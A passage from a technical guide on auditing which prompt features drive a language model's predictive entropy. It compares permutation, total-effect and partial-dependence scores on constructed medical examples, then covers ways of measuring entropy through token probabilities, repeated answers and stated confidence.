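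Shuffling the cue moves the line to different inputs, but half of all inputs still have it. The individual changes in entropy are large but cancel out, so the mean is still 0.436 and Entropy-PFI is 0.

| Line before the shuffle | Line after the shuffle | Share of inputs | Change in entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| absent | absent | 25% | 0 |
| absent | present | 25% | −0.474 |
| present | absent | 25% | +0.474 |
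| present | present | 25% | 0 |

Because its effect is purely additive, this cue would score zero without random assignment too. Random assignment extends the zero to cues that interact.

A second constructed example has such an interaction. Each medical case comes with notes from two colleagues, and each note either endorses or doubts a diagnosis. The model states 0.95 for its answer when the notes agree and 0.60 when they differ. Each colleague endorses half of the diagnoses, and the two notes agree in 90% of the hospital's records. The mean entropy on these records is 0.9 × 0.199 + 0.1 × 0.673 = 0.246 nats. Shuffling one colleague's notes reduces agreement to 50% and raises the mean entropy to 0.436 nats, so Entropy-PFI is 0.190.

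If the evaluator instead writes the notes, choosing "endorse" or "doubt" at random for each colleague, the notes agree in 50% of cases both before and after the shuffle. Entropy-PFI is then 0, although the model has not changed. More generally, if the notes agree in a share $r$ of the inputs, the score is 0.474 × ($r$ − 0.5). At 70% agreement it is 0.095, and at 30% it is −0.095.

The Entropy-PDP does not help here. If the evaluator sets the first note to "endorse" in every case, half of the second notes agree with it and the mean entropy is 0.436. Setting it to "doubt" gives the same mean. The curve for each note is therefore flat in both the hospital's records and the randomised test.

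In a finite test the score will rarely be exactly zero, which can mislead in the other direction. With 100 randomised cases, the share in which the notes agree typically differs from 50% by about five percentage points, which produces a score of about 0.024 nats, positive or negative, by chance. Repeating the shuffle does not remove this error, because the imbalance is in the original assignment. A fully crossed design, in which the evaluator presents every case with all four combinations of notes, removes the imbalance and makes the expected score exactly zero.

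### Absolute entropy change

The simplest repair is to drop the sign before averaging:

$$\text{Absolute entropy change}(j) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\,H_q(x_{i,-j}, \tilde{x}_{ij}) - H_q(x_i)\Big|$$

In the single-cue example, half of the inputs get a different value and the entropy on those inputs changes by 0.474 nats, so the score is 0.237. Each of the colleagues' notes also scores 0.237, both in the hospital's records and in the randomised test, because changing one note always turns agreement into disagreement or the reverse.

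An evaluator who has already computed Entropy-PFI needs no further model runs, since the formula uses the same pairs of entropies. However, the score does not show the direction of the change, so a cue that made the model much less certain would have the same score as one that made it much more certain.

The score also depends on how often the evaluator inserts the cue. If the line about the senior doctor appeared in only 10% of inputs, a shuffle would change its value in 18% of them, and the score would fall to 0.085 with no change in the model. To compare cues, the evaluator must therefore either insert them equally often or average only over the inputs where the cue's value changed, which gives 0.474 for this cue at any frequency. Absolute scores also need a baseline, because random variation in a model's output pushes them above zero even for a cue the model ignores.

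### Total effects and Jansen's estimator

Long before language models, engineers faced a similar problem when tracing the uncertainty in a simulation's output to its inputs. An input that sometimes raised the output and sometimes lowered it could seem to have no effect on average. The engineers' standard solution uses variances, which cannot cancel out. A Sobol' index is the share of the output's variance that comes from a given input. For an entropy audit, the output is the model's predictive entropy.

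There are two versions for a single feature. The first-order index measures what the feature does on average:

$$S_j = \frac{\mathrm{Var}\big(\mathbb{E}[H_q(X) \mid X_j]\big)}{\mathrm{Var}\big(H_q(X)\big)}$$

The total index, or total effect, also includes everything the feature does in combination with others. It is the share of the variance that remains, on average, when every other feature is fixed:

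$$T_j = \frac{\mathbb{E}\big[\mathrm{Var}(H_q(X) \mid X_{-j})\big]}{\mathrm{Var}\big(H_q(X)\big)}$$

Jansen's estimator computes the numerator from pairs of runs. It relies on the fact that two independent draws from one distribution differ, in mean square, by twice the variance. Half the mean squared change therefore estimates the variance that feature $j$ controls:

$$\hat{T}_j = \frac{\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big[H_q(x_{i,-j}, \tilde{x}_{ij}) - H_q(x_i)\big]^2}{\mathrm{Var}(H_q)}$$

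*A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (Puy, Becker and colleagues, 2020) describes the standard procedure. An evaluator draws two independent tables of inputs, A and B. For each feature, the evaluator copies table A and replaces that feature's column with the one from B. A shuffled column can replace the one from B. The evaluator then runs the model on A and on each copy. With 1,000 inputs per table and 20 features, this takes 21,000 runs.

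Puy and colleagues compared eight estimators of the total index while randomly varying the test function, the number of inputs, the number of runs and other settings. Jansen's estimator was among the most accurate, both at ranking inputs and at approximating the true values. But their test functions were mathematical formulas, so the comparison does not show how well the estimators perform with a language model's randomness.

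In the single-cue example, half the mean squared change is ½ × ½ × 0.474² = 0.0563, and the variance of the entropy is also 0.0563, so the total effect is 1. The first-order index is also 1, because the cue alone accounts for all the variation. In the randomised two-note test, each note has a total effect of 1 but a first-order index of 0. The two total effects add up to 2 because each includes the same interaction, so an evaluator cannot treat them as shares of a whole to divide among the features.

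Most real cues probably lie between these extremes. Suppose the line about the senior doctor affects only half of the questions, and the model states 0.95 on the other half whether or not the line is present. The cue's total effect is then 0.67 and its first-order index is 0.33, so half of the total effect comes from the cue's interaction with the type of question.

*Variable importance without impossible data* (2022) gives a rule for reading the first-order and total indices together. A feature is important if its first-order index is large and unimportant if its total index is small, but a small first-order index alone does not show whether the feature is important.

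*Pinpointing Pivot Points* (Rewolinski, Simson and colleagues, 2026) studies how choices in a data analysis affect its result. One of its artificial cases has the same structure as the two notes and shows how easily an audit can miss an interaction. Two yes-or-no choices affect accuracy only in combination, and switching either always moves it by five percentage points. Switching a third choice moves it by four points, whatever the others are. The variance-based total effect correctly ranked the first two choices above the third. A linear regression without interaction terms gave the first two an importance of zero, and several scores based on random forests also ranked the third choice first. An evaluator who regresses a model's entropy on a list of cues risks the same error.

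Total effects also explain why ordinary permutation importance can still work on randomised inputs when Entropy-PFI does not. Bénard, Da Veiga and Scornet (2021) prove in *MDA for random forests* that if features are independent, permutation importance based on squared error approaches twice the unnormalised total Sobol' index (the index before division by the variance) as the data grow. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026) show why for a perfect predictor in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*. The predictor's error before the shuffle is zero, so the rise in squared error equals the squared change in the prediction. Entropy-PFI uses entropy instead of the loss, so the changes it measures are not squared and can cancel.

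The choice between absolute and squared changes matters when a cue has rare, large effects. Suppose one cue changes the entropy of every input by 0.05 nats, and another changes the entropy of one input in ten by 0.5 nats. Their mean absolute changes are equal, but the second cue's mean squared change is ten times as large. For a safety audit, the second cue is arguably more worrying, which favours the squared version. The absolute version is easier to explain because it is measured in nats.

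A total effect is a share of the variation in a single test set. If the evaluator adds questions of widely varying difficulty, the denominator may grow and the cue's share may shrink, even though the cue affects each original question as much as before. When comparing test sets, it is safer to report the numerator as well.

### The range of the Entropy-PDP

The third alternative keeps the average but fixes the direction of the comparison. For a cue that is either present or absent, the evaluator computes the mean entropy with the cue in every input and the mean without it. For a feature with more values, the range runs from the highest to the lowest point of the curve:

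$$\text{Range}_j = \max_v \text{Entropy-PDP}_j(v) - \min_v \text{Entropy-PDP}_j(v)$$

*A Simple and Effective Model-Based Variable Importance Measure* (Greenwell, Boehmke and McCarthy, 2018) proposed scoring features by how far their partial dependence plots are from flat. It used the standard deviation of the plot's values for continuous features and, as a rough estimate of it, the range divided by four for categorical ones. The undivided range is easier to interpret in an audit. For the single cue, it is 0.673 − 0.199 = 0.474 nats, and the plot's two points also show that the cue lowers entropy.

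The hotel audit made the equivalent comparison, using the chance of a recommendation instead of entropy. It measured the average marginal component effect, which *Anytime-Valid Inference in Conjoint Experiments* (2026) defines as the average change in the probability of choosing an option when one attribute moves from a reference level to another, averaged over the other attributes. The effect is signed but doesn't cancel out under randomisation, because it always compares the new level with the reference level, whereas a shuffle mixes changes in both directions.

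For each of the two notes, however, the range is 0 because the opposite effects cancel. In a milder case, Baig and colleagues found that belonging to a chain lowered a hotel's chance of being recommended by 1.8 percentage points on average, but the drop was largest for an environmentally conscious couple and vanished for a business traveller.

### Finding the interaction

The Entropy-ICE curves show opposite effects that cancel out in the average. In the single-cue example, every curve falls by 0.474 nats when the line appears. When the first colleague's note changes from "doubt" to "endorse", half of the curves fall by 0.474 nats and half rise by the same amount. Sorting the curves by the second colleague's note separates the two groups completely.

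With many cues the evaluator will not know which one to sort by. Molnar and colleagues point out that individual curves reveal that a feature interacts with something but not with what, and suggest a partial dependence plot over two features at once. For two cues that are each present or absent (or, like the notes, have two values), this needs only four numbers:

$$I = H_{11} - H_{10} - H_{01} + H_{00}$$

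Here $H_{10}$ is the mean entropy with the first cue present and the second absent, and so on. If the effects of the cues on entropy add, $I$ is zero. For the notes, with "endorse" coded as 1, $I$ is 0.199 − 0.673 − 0.673 + 0.199 = −0.949. The evaluator can also calculate $I$ for a single question by writing all four versions of it, which avoids comparing different questions.

To judge whether an observed interaction could be due to chance, an auditor has to compare it with data that have no interaction. A plain shuffle is the wrong way to create those data. *LLM GerryMandering* (2026), which tests how language models treat combinations of identity labels such as caste, explains that shuffling an attribute removes its own effect along with any interaction, so almost any combination can look exceptional by comparison. The paper recommends a comparison that keeps the separate effects and removes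 only the interaction.

It also notes that whether two effects add depends on the scale of measurement. Suppose each of two cues adds 0.15 to a stated probability of 0.65, so that the model states 0.80 with one cue and 0.95 with both. The cues do not interact on the probability scale, but on the entropy scale, whichever cue is added first lowers entropy by 0.147 nats and the other lowers it by 0.302. An evaluator who finds an interaction in entropy should therefore check the stated probabilities before concluding that the model treats the combination specially.

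### Which score answers which question

All the values below come from the constructed examples.

| Score | Single cue | Two notes, randomised | Two notes, 90% agreement | Question |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy-PFI | 0 | 0 | 0.190 | Is the model more certain because this feature usually fits the others? |
| Absolute entropy change | 0.237 | 0.237 | 0.237 | How far does entropy move when the feature gets another value? |
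| Total effect | 1 | 1 | 2.78 with a free shuffle, 1 with a conditional one | How much of the variation in entropy does the feature control, alone or in combination? |
| Entropy-PDP range | 0.474 | 0 | 0 | How far does the feature move entropy on average? |
| Entropy-ICE curves | all fall by 0.474 | half fall, half rise | half fall, half rise | Does the effect differ between inputs? |

For a randomised test, an evaluator can reasonably report either the total effect or the absolute change, along with the difference between the two points of the Entropy-PDP. The total effect or absolute change shows whether the cue matters, and the difference shows whether the cue makes the model more or less certain on average. If the total effect or absolute change is large but the difference is near zero, the evaluator should look at the individual curves.

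The 2.78 in the table shows that, with observed data, the ratio can exceed 1 and so cannot always be read as a share of the variance. In the hospital's records, the notes nearly always agree, so the variance of the entropy is only 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.474² = 0.0203. The free shuffle creates many more conflicts, and half the mean squared change is 0.0563, which is 2.78 times the variance. Borgonovo and colleagues separate this free version from one that uses a conditional shuffle, which here gives a numerator of 0.0203 and a total effect of 1.

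The total effect can therefore be computed with conditional replacement, which avoids creating unnatural combinations, whereas Entropy-PFI is always zero under conditional replacement. But the conditional version can miss a feature that the model uses. In the clinic example, the blood test and the scan always agreed, so a conditional shuffle would never change a scan result, and the numerator would be zero even for a model that relied entirely on the scan. With a free shuffle, the numerator is zero only if the feature has no effect on entropy.

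### When the signed score is the right one

Entropy-PFI is still the right score when the inputs are observed data with their natural dependence and the question is whether the inputs corroborate each other. For example, the hospital might want to know how much of the model's confidence comes from its doctors usually agreeing. That amount is 0.190 nats, and no other score in the table measures it. The absolute change is the same whether the doctors agree in 90% of cases or in 50%.

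Bénard and colleagues split the mean squared change under a free shuffle into three parts. For entropy in the hospital's records, the split is 0.1126 = 0.0203 + 0.0563 + 0.0360. The first part is the variance that the note controls in the real records, and the second is the variance that it controls after the shuffle. The third is the squared shift in average entropy from breaking the link between the notes, 0.190². Bénard and colleagues found no clear interpretation for this third part in a score meant to measure accuracy, and regarded it as a flaw. Entropy-PFI averages the same shift without squaring it, and for entropy the shift is meaningful when the question is about corroboration.

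The score depends on both the model and the hospital. The same model would score lower at a hospital where the doctors agree less often, so an evaluator should also report how strongly the inputs depend on each other. An evaluator who has only a fully crossed test can still estimate the model's score at a particular hospital by combining the test's entropies for agreement (0.199) and disagreement (0.673) with the rate of agreement in the hospital's records.

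One audit can also use both kinds of score. If the evaluator inserts a randomised cue into real patient records, the cue's Entropy-PFI will be zero in expectation, but the lab results and medical history keep their natural relationship, so the signed score remains informative for those fields. Measuring the cue's effect requires the absolute change, the total effect or the difference between the two points of its Entropy-PDP.

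## Getting an entropy out of a language model

Entropy-PFI, the absolute entropy change and the total effect all start from the entropy of a model's prediction for one input. For a language model, the evaluator can replace the full predictive distribution with token probabilities, repeated answers, a stated probability for every option, or one stated confidence, depending on how much access the developer allows. Switching between them partway through an audit is unsafe because they can give different results, even for calibration, as token probabilities and stated numbers did in a study of census predictions.

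### Token probabilities over the answer options

The most direct method needs a question with a fixed set of answers, each starting with a different token. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, used it on eight classification tasks and 30 publicly available models. They constrained each model to answer with one of the options, took its raw scores for the option tokens, and converted the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

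$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Here $z_k$ is the score of option $k$. The evaluator puts these probabilities into the entropy formula. This requires only one run per prompt and one generated token.

The conversion leaves out every token that does not name an option. Suppose a model gives A, B, C and D probabilities of 0.60, 0.15, 0.04 and 0.01, and the remaining 0.20 goes to words such as "The". Dividing by 0.80 raises A's probability to 0.75, and the entropy is 0.734 nats. A change of wording that made the model more likely to begin with "The" could leave the entropy unchanged or shift it for reasons unrelated to confidence, so the evaluator should also record the total probability on the options. If several tokens name the same option, such as "A" with and without a space before it, the evaluator should add their probabilities together.

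Few frontier models still return token probabilities. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, developers must remove the settings that request them unless they set a model's reasoning effort to "none", which makes it answer without reasoning first. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol don't have the "none" option. OpenAI's *Changelog* (2026) also lists token probabilities as unsupported on Astra. For models that do return them, OpenAI's *Create chat completion* gives a limit of 20 tokens per position.

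Google added token probabilities to Gemini on its Vertex AI service in July 2025, when Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, presented them as a way to build more reliable applications, but it later withdrew them from newer models. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a developer reports that requests to two Gemini 3 models had worked until that day and then returned an error. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models (3.1 Pro, 3.6 Flash)*, asked whether this was a fault, and the reply on Google's forum was that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return token probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but in September 2026 Google (2026) limited the 2.5 models to people who had used them before. Anthropic lets developers call Claude with software written for OpenAI's models, but the Chinese edition of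 its guide, *OpenAI SDK 相容性*, lists the field for token probabilities as always empty.

| Model | Token probabilities |
|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | none |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | up to 20 per position, only with reasoning off |
| Gemini 3.X | none |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | yes, for past users only |
| Claude, through OpenAI's software | none |
| Open-weight model on the evaluator's own computers | all tokens |

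The forum reply covers only the 3.X models, so an evaluator of Gemini 4 has to send a test request, preferably in the exact format of the audit. In *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a developer reports that both models returned token probabilities with reasoning off, but an empty list when the request also required a fixed data format for the answer.

The limit of 20 tokens has little effect on the entropy. An option missing from the list has a probability no higher than the lowest one shown. If the lowest is 0.001, the missing option can add at most 0.007 nats.

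A more serious problem is that many models put nearly all the probability on one option. Zhang and colleagues found this in instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests. If the token entropy is already close to zero, a cue that makes the model more confident can hardly lower it.

Turning reasoning off also changes the system under test. A hospital that uses GPT-6 Sol with reasoning on learns little from an audit of the model with reasoning off. For some models, this compromise isn't available. Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) state that Gemini 4 Neon and Gemini 4 Hydrogen return an error if a developer requests the minimal thinking level.

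### The answer token after a chain of reasoning

Full access would not solve the problem for reasoning models. By the time such a model writes its answer, its chain of reasoning has usually determined the answer, so the answer token has a probability close to one. Suppose half of a model's chains lead with certainty to answer A and half to answer B. The token entropy is 0 after every chain, but an evaluator who asks the question repeatedly gets each answer half the time, so the answer entropy is 0.693 nats, the maximum for two answers.

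With $R$ for the chain and $Y$ for the answer to prompt $x$, the two quantities are related by

$$H(Y \mid x) = H(Y \mid x, R) + I(Y; R \mid x)$$

The left side is the answer entropy. The first term on the right is the token entropy at the answer, averaged over all the chains the model might write. The second is the mutual information between chain and answer, which measures how much the choice of chain determines the answer. Mutual information is never negative, so the average token entropy is at most the answer entropy.

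| How the chains end | Average token entropy | Mutual information | Answer entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| all certain of A | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| half certain of A, half certain of B | 0 | 0.693 | 0.693 |
| half give A 0.90, half give B 0.90 | 0.325 | 0.368 | 0.693 |
| all give A and B 0.50 each | 0.693 | 0 | 0.693 |

A single chain can also overstate the entropy. If nine chains in ten end with all the probability on A and one ends with it split evenly between A and B, the answer entropy is 0.199 nats, but an evaluator who sampled only the split chain would record 0.693.

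An audit that uses only the entropy at the answer token can miss a cue that influences the reasoning. Suppose a line saying that a senior doctor agrees raises the share of chains ending in A from 50% to 95%, and the model is still certain of its answer at the end of every chain. Answer entropy falls by 0.495 nats, but token entropy is zero with and without the line, so every score computed from token entropy is also zero.

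Looking for uncertainty earlier in the chain is harder than it sounds, because many words can continue a sentence without affecting the answer. Wen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations*, give an example in which a model tracks football players who swap positions. At the start of its last sentence, the model gave "At" a probability of 0.252, "After" 0.222 and "Now" 0.173, and all three led to the same answer. Earlier it had chosen between "left" (0.773) and "right" (0.222) for a player's new position, which determined the answer. The choice among the three opening words contributes 0.985 nats of token entropy, while the choice between "left" and "right" contributes only 0.533. ("Right" was correct.)

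Wen and colleagues instead slightly perturb the numerical representations of the preceding tokens and measure how much each token's probability changes. In a Llama model's responses to math problems, flagging 10% of the reasoning with this method caught the first wrong step in 45% of cases, compared with 20% for token entropy. The method can help an evaluator find where a cue takes effect, but it requires an open-weight model and does not produce an answer entropy. It also does not measure the uncertainty of a whole series of outputs, for which researchers have proposed entropy games.

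### Repeated answers grouped by meaning

An evaluator can compute entropy from a model's text alone by asking the same question repeatedly, grouping the answers by meaning, and using each group's share of the answers as its probability. Kuhn and colleagues introduced this method for open-ended answers in 2023 under the name semantic entropy, and Farquhar and colleagues made it widely known in 2024 as a way to detect a model's fabrications. In an audit, the evaluator should ask the question in a separate conversation each time and group only the final answers, without the reasoning. For multiple-choice questions, the evaluator only needs to match letters. For open questions, a second model judges whether one answer follows from another.

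If ten answers split into groups of seven, two and one, the entropy estimate is 0.802 nats. The estimate includes the effect of the reasoning, since each answer comes from a new chain of reasoning.

Evaluators who also have token probabilities can use them to weight the groups, but they should check that their formula gives a true entropy. Zhang and colleagues sampled five responses per question, added up the probabilities of the responses in each group, and defined semantic entropy as the unweighted average of −ln *p* over the groups. For two groups with probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, this average is 1.204 nats, although the entropy of two outcomes cannot exceed 0.693. If all five responses mean the same thing but are worded differently, each with a probability of 0.05, the formula gives −ln 0.25, or 1.386 nats, although the entropy of a single group is zero. Such scores may still rank questions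 usefully, which is how Zhang and colleagues used them, but an audit that reports changes in nats needs group probabilities that add up to one, with each group's −ln *p* weighted by *p*.

Grouping errors can produce false effects. If the second model treats "Paris" and "the French capital" as different answers, a model that alternates between them appears to have an entropy of 0.693 nats. A cue that makes answers longer or more formal could then seem to change the model's uncertainty when it has changed only the style. An evaluator can check for this by hand-grouping a sample of answers given with and without the cue.

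Answer entropy also depends on how much randomness the provider allows, which is usually controlled by temperature. For a model that answers with a single token, halving the temperature squares the odds, so probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1 become 0.988 and 0.012, and entropy falls from 0.325 to 0.066 nats. GPT-6 Astra does not accept a custom temperature, and Google Cloud announced in July 2026 that Gemini 3.6 Flash and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite ignore one. For these models, the evaluator therefore measures entropy at the provider's setting. This suits an audit of the product people use but makes comparisons between providers doubtful.

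A provider can also replace the model during the audit. In October 2026, for example, Google began routing requests for Gemini 3.7 Flash to Gemini 3.8 Flash. An evaluator who collected answers to the original prompts before the change and answers to the shuffled prompts after it would have compared two different models. Sending both versions of each prompt at about the same time avoids this.

Cost is the main drawback. The total-effect procedure requires 21,000 prompts for 1,000 inputs and 20 features. The figures below assume 500 tokens per prompt and, except in the first row, 1,000 tokens per response, including reasoning. They use OpenAI's standard prices for Luna and Sol, and the prices in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, which are $10 per million input tokens and $50 per million output tokens.

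| Method | Model | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Token probabilities, one-token answer | GPT-6 Luna, reasoning off | $1.06 |
| Ten repeated answers | GPT-6 Luna | $116 |
| Ten repeated answers | GPT-6 Sol | $2,310 |
| Ten repeated answers | GPT-6 Astra | $11,550 |
| One stated confidence | GPT-6 Astra | $1,155 |

Later methods try to avoid repeated sampling or to capture more detail. Kernel Language Entropy replaces the all-or-nothing grouping with degrees of similarity, and Semantic Entropy Probes use a model's internal activity in a single run to predict the result of repeated sampling. *SPANUQ* (Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues, 2026) describes both and extends the second to individual claims within an answer. In its example, "Marie Curie was a Polish physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1901", the uncertainty is 0.08 for "Polish physicist" and 0.81 for "1901", which is wrong. Zhang, Zhuang and colleagues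 trained a small network to predict the share of repeated responses that would fail to support each claim. On five open-weight models, the network was 10 to 20 times faster than sampling and separated uncertain claims from certain ones better than the sampling methods tested.

These predictors are poorly suited to auditing cues. They need access to the model's internal activity, which closed providers don't allow, and they must be trained separately for each model. They are also trained on ordinary prompts, so if the predicted uncertainty falls when the evaluator inserts a cue, either the model's answers have become more uniform or the predictor has reacted to an unfamiliar prompt. To find out which, the evaluator needs repeated answers for at least some of the questions.

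### Errors from small samples

An entropy that an evaluator computes from shares of repeated answers is too low on average. The extreme case is a single answer, which always gives an entropy of zero. With more answers, the observed shares still tend to be less even than the true probabilities, and rare answers may not appear at all. For $K$ possible answer groups and $N$ answers, the average error is approximately

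$$-\frac{K-1}{2N}$$

With four groups and ten answers, this is −0.15 nats. The approximation is already good for simple cases at ten answers. If two answers are equally likely, it predicts an average estimate of 0.643 nats, while the exact average is 0.640 and the true entropy is 0.693. An evaluator can add $(K-1)/2N$ back to the estimate, but $K$ is often unknown for open questions, and counting only the groups that appeared makes the correction too small. An estimate from ten answers also can't exceed ln 10, or 2.303 nats, however many different answers the model might give.

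The bias largely cancels when an evaluator subtracts one entropy from another if the number of groups is the same, but not if a cue narrows the range of answers. Suppose a cue reduces four equally likely answers to two, a true fall of 0.693 nats. With ten sampled answers per prompt, the estimate is too low by about 0.15 nats before the cue and 0.05 after, so the measured fall would be only about 0.59.

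Random error is a bigger problem for the absolute entropy change. Suppose the model gives one answer with probability 0.9 and another with probability 0.1, whether or not a cue is present. Two independent sets of ten answers would still differ in estimated entropy by 0.23 nats on average, which is almost the same as the strong cue's absolute entropy change in the single-cue example (0.237). Reducing the error to about 0.05 would take about 200 answers per prompt, which would cost $231,000 for GPT-6 Astra under the assumptions above.

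Other remedies take less computation. Random errors for individual prompts average out in the difference between the two points of a cue's Entropy-PDP, so with 1,000 prompts and ten answers each, the standard error in this example is only about 0.01 nats. The same random error adds 0.046 to the total effect's numerator, which was 0.056 for the strong cue. An evaluator can estimate this addition by collecting a second set of answers for both the original and the altered prompts, and then subtract it. Subtraction works for squared changes because the variances of independent errors add. Absolute changes have no equally simple correction, so the total effect is the better choice with repeated answers.

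### A stated probability for each option

If repeated answers cost too much, the evaluator can ask the model to state a probability for every option. A reply of 0.70, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05 gives an entropy of 0.914 nats. This method takes one response per prompt and works with any model that follows instructions. The calculation doesn't require grouping answers or depend directly on the sampling temperature. For an open question, the model can list its most likely answers with a probability for each and one for "something else". The calculated entropy is then a lower bound, because "something else" may cover many answers.

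The stated probabilities may not add up to one. Dividing each by their sum fixes this but can hide an effect. If a cue raised every figure by 10%, taking the total from 1.00 to 1.10, division would restore the original distribution and the entropy would not change. The evaluator should therefore keep the original figures. Rounding also affects entropy. An answer of 100% for one option has an entropy of 0, while 99% for one option and 1% for another gives 0.056 nats. A cue that makes the model round up could account for much of a measured fall in entropy.

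Asking for a complete list may also change the answer, because it makes the model consider alternatives it might otherwise have ignored. If the product never asks for such a list, the audit would then describe a different task from the product's. The model also states its distribution after a particular chain of reasoning, so the identity above still applies. If half of the chains lead the model to state 0.90 for A and half lead it to state 0.90 for B, each stated distribution has an entropy of 0.325 nats, but their average has an entropy of 0.693 nats. Repeating each prompt a few times would show whether this happens.

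### One stated confidence

Often an evaluator has only an answer and one number. Zhang and colleagues, in their comparison of 30 models, asked for a score from 0 (no belief in the answer) to 10 (full confidence) and divided it by ten. Such a number fixes only a range for the entropy. With $p$ on the chosen answer and $K$ options, the range is

$$h(p) \;\le\; H \;\le\; h(p) + (1-p)\ln(K-1), \qquad h(p) = -p\ln p - (1-p)\ln(1-p)$$

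The entropy is lowest when one alternative has all the remaining probability and highest when the alternatives share it equally. With four options and a stated confidence of 0.70, the entropy is between 0.611 and 0.940 nats. If $p$ is below 0.5 and the model always chooses its likeliest answer, the minimum is higher, because no alternative can exceed $p$. For open-ended answers, the entropy has no upper limit. Spreading the remaining 0.30 evenly over 1,000 answers gives 2.683 nats, and spreading it over a million gives 4.756.

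The range of possible entropies is often too wide to show whether the entropy rose or fell. Suppose a cue raises the stated confidence from 0.70 to 0.80 on a four-option question. The entropy is between 0.611 and 0.940 nats before the cue and between 0.500 and 0.720 nats after it, so the cue may have lowered the entropy by up to 0.440 nats or raised it by up to 0.109. The evaluator could be sure that the entropy fell only if the stated confidence reached about 0.85.

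One way around this is to consider only whether the answer is right or wrong, which leaves two outcomes and an entropy of exactly $h(p)$. But converting $p$ into $h(p)$ adds no information and distorts $p$ in two ways.

Converting stated confidence to entropy hides some changes in confidence and reverses the direction of others. A fall from 0.6 to 0.4 leaves $h(p)$ at 0.673 nats, although the answer is now rated more likely wrong than right. A further fall to 0.2 lowers $h(p)$ to 0.500, which an entropy-based score would record as an increase in certainty.

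Converting stated confidence to entropy also gives more weight to changes near the ends of the scale. The slope of $h(p)$ has magnitude $|\ln\frac{p}{1-p}|$, which is 0.405 at 0.60 and 2.944 at 0.95, so a small change in confidence affects entropy about seven times as much at 0.95 as at 0.60. A cue that moves confidence from 0.95 to 0.97 changes entropy slightly more (0.064 nats) than one that moves it from 0.60 to 0.70 (0.062 nats), though few users would consider the first cue more influential.

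### Attributing the stated number directly

When one stated confidence is all that the evaluator has, it is better to leave entropy out and attribute the number itself. This is also the right choice when users see the number and act on it, since the audit then explains what influences them, whether or not the number tracks any uncertainty inside the model. With $c(x)$ for the stated confidence on input $x$, the absolute change becomes

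$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big|\,c(x_{i,-j}, \tilde{x}_{ij}) - c(x_i)\Big|$$

This measure is 17.5 percentage points for the line about the senior doctor, which raises stated confidence from 0.60 to 0.95, when the evaluator inserts the line in a random half of the inputs. The difference between average confidence with and without the line is 35 points. The total effect can also be calculated from stated confidence instead of entropy. The signed permutation score still has an expected value of zero for a randomised cue after this change, because the proof works for the average of any function of the inputs.

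In percentage points, a rise from 0.95 to 0.99 equals a rise from 0.60 to 0.64, although the first cuts the implied error rate from one in 20 to one in 100. If such differences matter, as they might when a system acts without review above a certain confidence, the evaluator can use the log-odds, $\ln\frac{c}{1-c}$, which rise by 1.65 in the first case and 0.17 in the second. Log-odds always increase with confidence, whereas entropy is the same at 0.6 and 0.4. They are infinite at 100%, so the evaluator has to set a maximum such as 99.5% and check how much the results depend on it.

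Entropy is worth the extra work when it matters how a model spreads probability among the alternatives. A doctor may need to know whether the remaining 30% of the probability is on one other diagnosis or spread over ten, because a single test might settle the first case but not the second. Only a distribution over the options or a set of repeated answers can show this.

In every case, the evaluator should record the answer along with the number, because stated confidence, like entropy, can stay the same when the answer reverses. For a yes-or-no question, the evaluator can fix this by converting every reply into a probability of "yes", so that a switch from 90% "yes" to 90% "no" counts as a fall from 0.90 to 0.10. With more than two options, the stated confidence in a new answer does not give the probability of the original one, so the evaluator has to report separately how often the answer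 changes.

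## Dividing a prompt into features and replacing them

In the table a statistical model receives, each column is a feature. A language model receives text, so the evaluator has to decide where each feature begins and ends and what to replace it with. Both decisions affect the score. For example, deleting the line about the senior doctor tests something different from replacing it with a line saying that the doctor disagrees.

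### Units and their replacements

| Feature | Valid replacement | What the replacement can break |
|---|---|---|
| Field of a structured record, such as "Age: 50" | the whole field from another record, or a fixed reference value | agreement with the other fields |
| Span of free text, such as "pretty dark" | a clarification, or a paraphrase with the same meaning | references elsewhere in the text |
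| Added cue, such as the line about the senior doctor | removal, or a neutral line of similar length | the length and flow of the prompt |
| Wording or order | another version with the same content | the position of everything else |

In a structured record, the natural unit is a label together with its value. *TabSHAP* (2026), which explains how language models classify records, removes the two together because removing a smaller unit can leave a wrong value. In its example, removing the "5" from "Age: 50" leaves "Age: 0".

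Removing a field can also cause problems, because its absence can be informative. A model may take a missing scan result to mean that no doctor thought a scan was necessary. Writing "unknown" doesn't solve this. In *Interpretable Probability Estimation with LLMs via Shapley Reconstruction*, Nan, Wen and colleagues (2026) warn that a language model can overestimate a person's risk of disease just because some of the information is "unknown". Replacing the field's value with one from another record avoids gaps and uses only values that real patients had.

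Free text is not already divided into features. Lee, Yoon and Lee (2026), in *Localizing Input Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Models via Shapley Values*, use "ambiguous spans", the smallest coherent phrases that have several plausible interpretations. In one of their staged medical interviews, a patient describes phlegm as "pretty dark", which could mean that it contains pus or blood, and the doctor next asks about blood. An evaluator can replace such a phrase with a clarification or a paraphrase. A clarification adds information and can reasonably change the model's confidence, but a paraphrase adds none, so any change it causes is an effect of wording.

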